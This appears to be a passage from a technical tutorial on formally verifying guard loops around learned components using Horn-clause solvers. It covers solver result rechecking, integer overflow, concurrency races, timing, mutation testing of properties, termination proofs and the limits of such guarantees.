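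If an invariant fails a check, it doesn't prove the program safe, but the program may still be safe. When Otoni and colleagues rechecked Spacer's invariants for linear problems from the 2022 competition, the SMT solver cvc5 found violations in 695 of 16,232 clause checks, caused by a fault in how Spacer transformed clauses internally.

SMT solvers can have bugs too, so Otoni and colleagues added a second layer, in which the SMT solver writes out a proof and a separate program checks it. The checkers rejected 562 of cvc5's proofs because of incorrect steps. Two of the four checkers also had bugs, but these made them stop with an error rather than accept a bad proof. Proof size is a practical obstacle, since the largest proof was 699 megabytes.

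CHC-COMP tried the first layer in 2025 with three Horn solvers and three SMT solvers. Ernst and colleagues give these counts:

| Horn solver | Invariants returned | Z3 confirmed | cvc5 confirmed | Princess confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldarica | 3,893 | 3,365 | 140 | 2,878 |
| Golem | 1,457 | 1,457 | 1,365 | 1,091 |
| Theta | 653 | 615 | 641 | 563 |

An invariant that the SMT solver doesn't confirm may still be correct, because the solver can run out of time or fail to read the file. Ernst and colleagues suspect that a fault in the tool chain caused cvc5's figure of 140. Theta's total is low partly because a configuration mistake kept it from moving past its first strategy, according to *Theta as a Horn Solver*.

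Princess's agreement with Eldarica is weaker evidence than Z3's, because Eldarica uses Princess as its SMT solver. Two of the Eldarica bugs that Kaindlstorfer and colleagues found were in Princess, and the developers think one had been there since about 2010. Similarly, an engineer should check Spacer's invariants with something other than Z3, because Spacer is part of Z3.

In 2026 the competition made this a regular track. Bajczi and Britikov explain that an invariant counts there only if at least one SMT solver validates it. The problem that the organisers had wrongly labelled safe, relying on LoAT's result, shows why this check is worthwhile. Jiang identifies it as s_split_50_000, from a folder named "aeval-unsafe". HornCraft derived false from its clauses, and the derivation passed a step-by-step replay. The problem therefore has no invariant, and any that LoAT had supplied would have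 failed the recheck.

Engineers no longer have to build these checks themselves. *PyCHC* (Becchi, Blicha and colleagues, 2026) presents a Python framework that sends clauses to several Horn solvers and certifies the answers with independent SMT solvers and proof checkers. Becchi and colleagues used it on competition problems and found several issues in different versions of Eldarica, Golem and Spacer. According to the project's web page (USI Verification and Security, *PyCHC*), the framework also covers "unsafe" verdicts, using the checkable proofs developed in *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Horn Solving* (Otoni, Blicha and colleagues, 2025).

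### Numbers that wrap around

A correct proof about the clauses doesn't establish that the program is safe if the program behaves differently from them. Suppose the budget loop rejects negative amounts and stores its numbers as signed 32-bit integers, which hold values up to 2,147,483,647. It has spent 60 and has nothing pending. The learned component, perhaps after misreading an account number as a price, proposes a = 2,147,483,647.

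The guard computes 60 + 0 + 2,147,483,647, which is 60 more than the largest number that fits, so the result wraps around to −2,147,483,589. That is below 100, so the loop accepts the proposal. The next settlement pays out more than two billion and sets s to −2,147,483,589, which leaves room for another payment of the same size.

The proof over mathematical integers misses this. Switching the clauses to 32-bit bit-vectors is not enough by itself, because s never exceeds 100 in wrapped arithmetic, as in the earlier 8-bit example. The query has to refer to the money that leaves the account. One way is to add a 64-bit total p, used only in the proof, which starts at 0 and grows by r at each settlement:

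- Settle: Inv(s, r, p) → Inv(s + r, 0, p + r)
- Limit: Inv(s, r, p) ∧ p > 100 → false

A solver can now report the failing run: propose 60, settle, propose 2,147,483,647, settle.

The simplest repair to the program is a range test that rejects any a outside 0 to 100 before the guard adds anything. Then s and r never fall below 0, s + r never exceeds 100, and the guard's sum is at most 200. Nothing can wrap, so the 32-bit program takes exactly the steps that the integer clauses describe. The engineer can prove this with one more query over the integers:

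Inv(s, r) ∧ 0 ≤ a ≤ 100 ∧ s + r + a > 2,147,483,647 → false.

This is usually a better choice than bit-vectors, since solvers are much more successful with integers.

The range test has to come before the addition because the C standard leaves signed overflow undefined. If the program adds first and then checks whether the sum is smaller than s + r, which would indicate overflow for a non-negative a, a compiler may assume that overflow never happens and delete the check.

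### Concurrency, timing and the compiler

Suppose two workers share a budget of 100, of which 60 is already spent. Each receives a proposal to spend 40, checks that 60 + 40 does not exceed 100, and adds 40 to r. After settlement, the loop has spent 140. This can happen even if each addition to r is atomic, because the second worker does its check before the first worker adds to r.

To find this bug, the clauses need a place for each worker's accepted but unrecorded amount. Let Two(s, r, a, b) hold these amounts in a and b, with 0 for none. The first worker then has two clauses, and the second has the same two with a and b exchanged:

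- Test: Two(s, r, 0, b) ∧ s + r + a ≤ 100 → Two(s, r, a, b)
- Add: Two(s, r, a, b) → Two(s, r + a, 0, b)

With these clauses, the solver can report a run in which both workers pass the test before either adds its amount. A lock or a database transaction fixes the program by making the test and the addition a single step, which makes the original clauses accurate again.

The clauses also represent time only as steps, so the proof doesn't cover a step that takes longer than expected. In the server room from the section on contracts, the learned component may act while the temperature is at most 28 degrees, and the room warms by at most 2 degrees per step. If a step is supposed to take five minutes but the component once takes fifteen to answer, the room can reach 34 degrees before the switch checks the temperature again. A timer that starts full cooling when no answer arrives in time would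 prevent this, but the proof would then depend on the timer.

Moon and Varshney state openly that their model of PocketFlow leaves out concurrency, side channels, timing and hardware faults. It also relies on Dafny's compiler to turn the verified loop into Python correctly. They tested the compiled program on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only the permitted ones. That is reassuring, but it is a test of the compiler's output on some inputs and not a proof. (Overflow is less of a worry there, since Python's integers have no fixed width.)

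### Properties that miss the failure

The solver proves only the queries it receives. A useful way to find out how much they cover is to put deliberate mistakes into the program and see whether the verdict changes. Here are five mistakes in the budget loop, over mathematical integers, first with the original query s > 100 and then with the query about p, the money actually paid:

| Deliberate mistake | Query s > 100 | Query p > 100 |
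|---|---|---|
| No guard | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Guard ignores pending payments | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Settlement does not reset r | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Settlement does not add r to s | Safe | Unsafe |
| Guard uses < instead of ≤ | Safe | Safe |

The fourth row shows a gap in the original property. The loop pays the money but does not record it, so s stays at 0 while payments continue without limit. The property covered only the loop's own records, and nothing in the clauses connected those records to the payments. With p in the clauses, the correct loop is still safe, and its invariant gains the condition p = s.

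A mistake that leaves the verdict at "safe" doesn't always reveal a weak property. In the last row, the changed guard refuses a payment that would bring the total to exactly 100, which is a nuisance but causes no extra spending. Someone has to look at each surviving mistake and decide whether the property is too weak.

The location of the deliberate mistakes also matters. Moon and Varshney's sabotaged versions changed only the proof, not the program or the safety rule, so they could not reveal that one rule applied to a list that was always empty.

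Rules of the form "whenever A happens, B must hold" need a further test, because they are true if A never happens. Suppose any payment above 50 needs a person's approval:

Pay(a, ok) ∧ a > 50 ∧ ok = 0 → false.

If a faulty translation always passes 0 to Pay as the amount, the solver will return "safe" whether or not the program asks for approval. To detect this, the engineer deletes the condition ok = 0 and runs the solver again. The new query checks whether any payment above 50 can occur, approved or not, and the correct result is "unsafe". If the solver still returns "safe", the original rule never applied to any payment.

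These tests cannot supply a rule that nobody thought of. Of the three reasons Moon and Varshney give for why a deployed system might fail, Dafny detects only a failed proof. It does not detect an effect that bypasses the verified loop or a policy that leaves out part of what its authors wanted.

### Loops that are safe because they do nothing

If the budget loop's guard rejects every proposal, s stays at 0 and the loop is safe. In Moon and Varshney's theorem, a rejected action likewise counts as an event with no effect, so a framework that rejects every action satisfies the policy.

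Part of the remedy is to add a query that should return "unsafe", like the one for the estimate loop. Here it can be Inv(s, r) ∧ s = 100 → false, which states that the loop never uses its whole budget. But an "unsafe" answer shows only that at least one run uses it all, and an engineer may want to know that every run does useful work.

That is a progress, or liveness, property. A run violates a safety property at some definite step, but it can violate a progress property only by going on forever, or by stopping, without delivering what it should. Rümmer notes that a solution for the Fibonacci program proves partial correctness, which means the result is right if the program ends.

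To prove that a loop ends, one can look for a ranking function, a whole number f(x) that falls with every step and is never negative when a step is possible. If the engineer supplies f, two queries are enough:

- Inv(x) ∧ Tr(x, x′) ∧ f(x′) ≥ f(x) → false
- Inv(x) ∧ Tr(x, x′) ∧ f(x) < 0 → false

For an agent loop that has taken n of at most N steps, f can be N − n. Every step requires n < N and adds 1 to n, so both queries succeed and the loop stops after at most N steps, though it may leave the task unfinished. The proof holds only if each call to the model returns, so the code needs a time limit on these calls.

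If nobody can supply f, the solver has to find a termination argument itself. The clauses can define a relation T(x, y) for "the loop can get from x to y in one or more steps", but T must also have no infinite chain, and a Horn clause can't express that. Some solvers accept this requirement as an extra kind of condition, while others use different techniques. SV-COMP's *15th Competition on Software Verification* (2026) scores termination in a separate category, and LoAT was part of the entry that came third in it.

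The budget loop is meant to run forever and should settle every pending payment. The original version may not, because nothing prevents an endless series of rejected proposals while a payment of 5 waits. Adding a deadline turns this requirement into a safety property. Let w count the steps since the last settlement. The program allows a proposal only if w < 10, and the query is w > 10 → false. If the programmer forgets the condition w < 10, the solver can return a run of 11 proposals without a settlement. With the condition, w ≤ 10 is an inductive invariant.

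This still permits the loop to freeze at w = 10, so the engineer must check separately that some step is possible in every state that satisfies the invariant. Here Settle is always possible, so the check passes. If Settle had to wait for an outside payment service, the check would fail whenever that service was down.

Proving progress can also require an assumption about the learned component. If a havoc models the component as returning any value, "the loop eventually buys something" is false, because the component may propose an unaffordable 1,000 every time. A proof would have to assume that it eventually proposes an affordable amount. Alternatively, the program can pass the decision to a person after ten rejections, and a solver can prove that it always does so.

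### Harm in the content

Suppose the component proposes 40 for an invoice from a fraudster. The loop pays, s rises to 40, and the state is the same as after a payment of 40 to an honest supplier. Any query about s, r or p therefore has the same answer in both cases.

Some harms of this kind can be ruled out by proof if the state records more. If each proposal names a payee d, and a table w marks the suppliers that a person has approved, the clause Pay(d, w) ∧ w[d] ≠ 1 → false rules out payments to anyone else. The fraudster could still be among the approved suppliers, but that depends on how the company approves them.

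The properties that matter in free text often can't be recorded in a program variable. A customer-service agent may use an approved tool to tell a customer that the shop accepts returns for 90 days when the limit is 30. If only the number matters, the program can insert it from a database and let the model write the rest of the message. But no variable measures whether the rest is honest, so Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their guarantee. They suggest pairing such proofs with statistical methods that bound how often a model's output breaks a rule, and leave a formal way to combine the two kinds of guarantee to future work.

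### What remains to be trusted

An engineer with a rechecked proof need not trust the Horn solver or, with a havoc, the learned component. The proof still depends on the following:

- the SMT solver that rechecked the invariant, or the proof checker if there is a second layer
- the translation from code to clauses, including the width of numbers and the choice of which operations count as one step
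- the compiler, language runtime, operating system and hardware
- the parser that turns the component's reply into a value of the expected type
- the totals, clocks and sensor readings that the loop takes as input
- the absence of any route to the outside world that avoids the guard
- the queries, as a description of everything that must not happen
- the contract on the component and the model of the physical system, if the proof uses them
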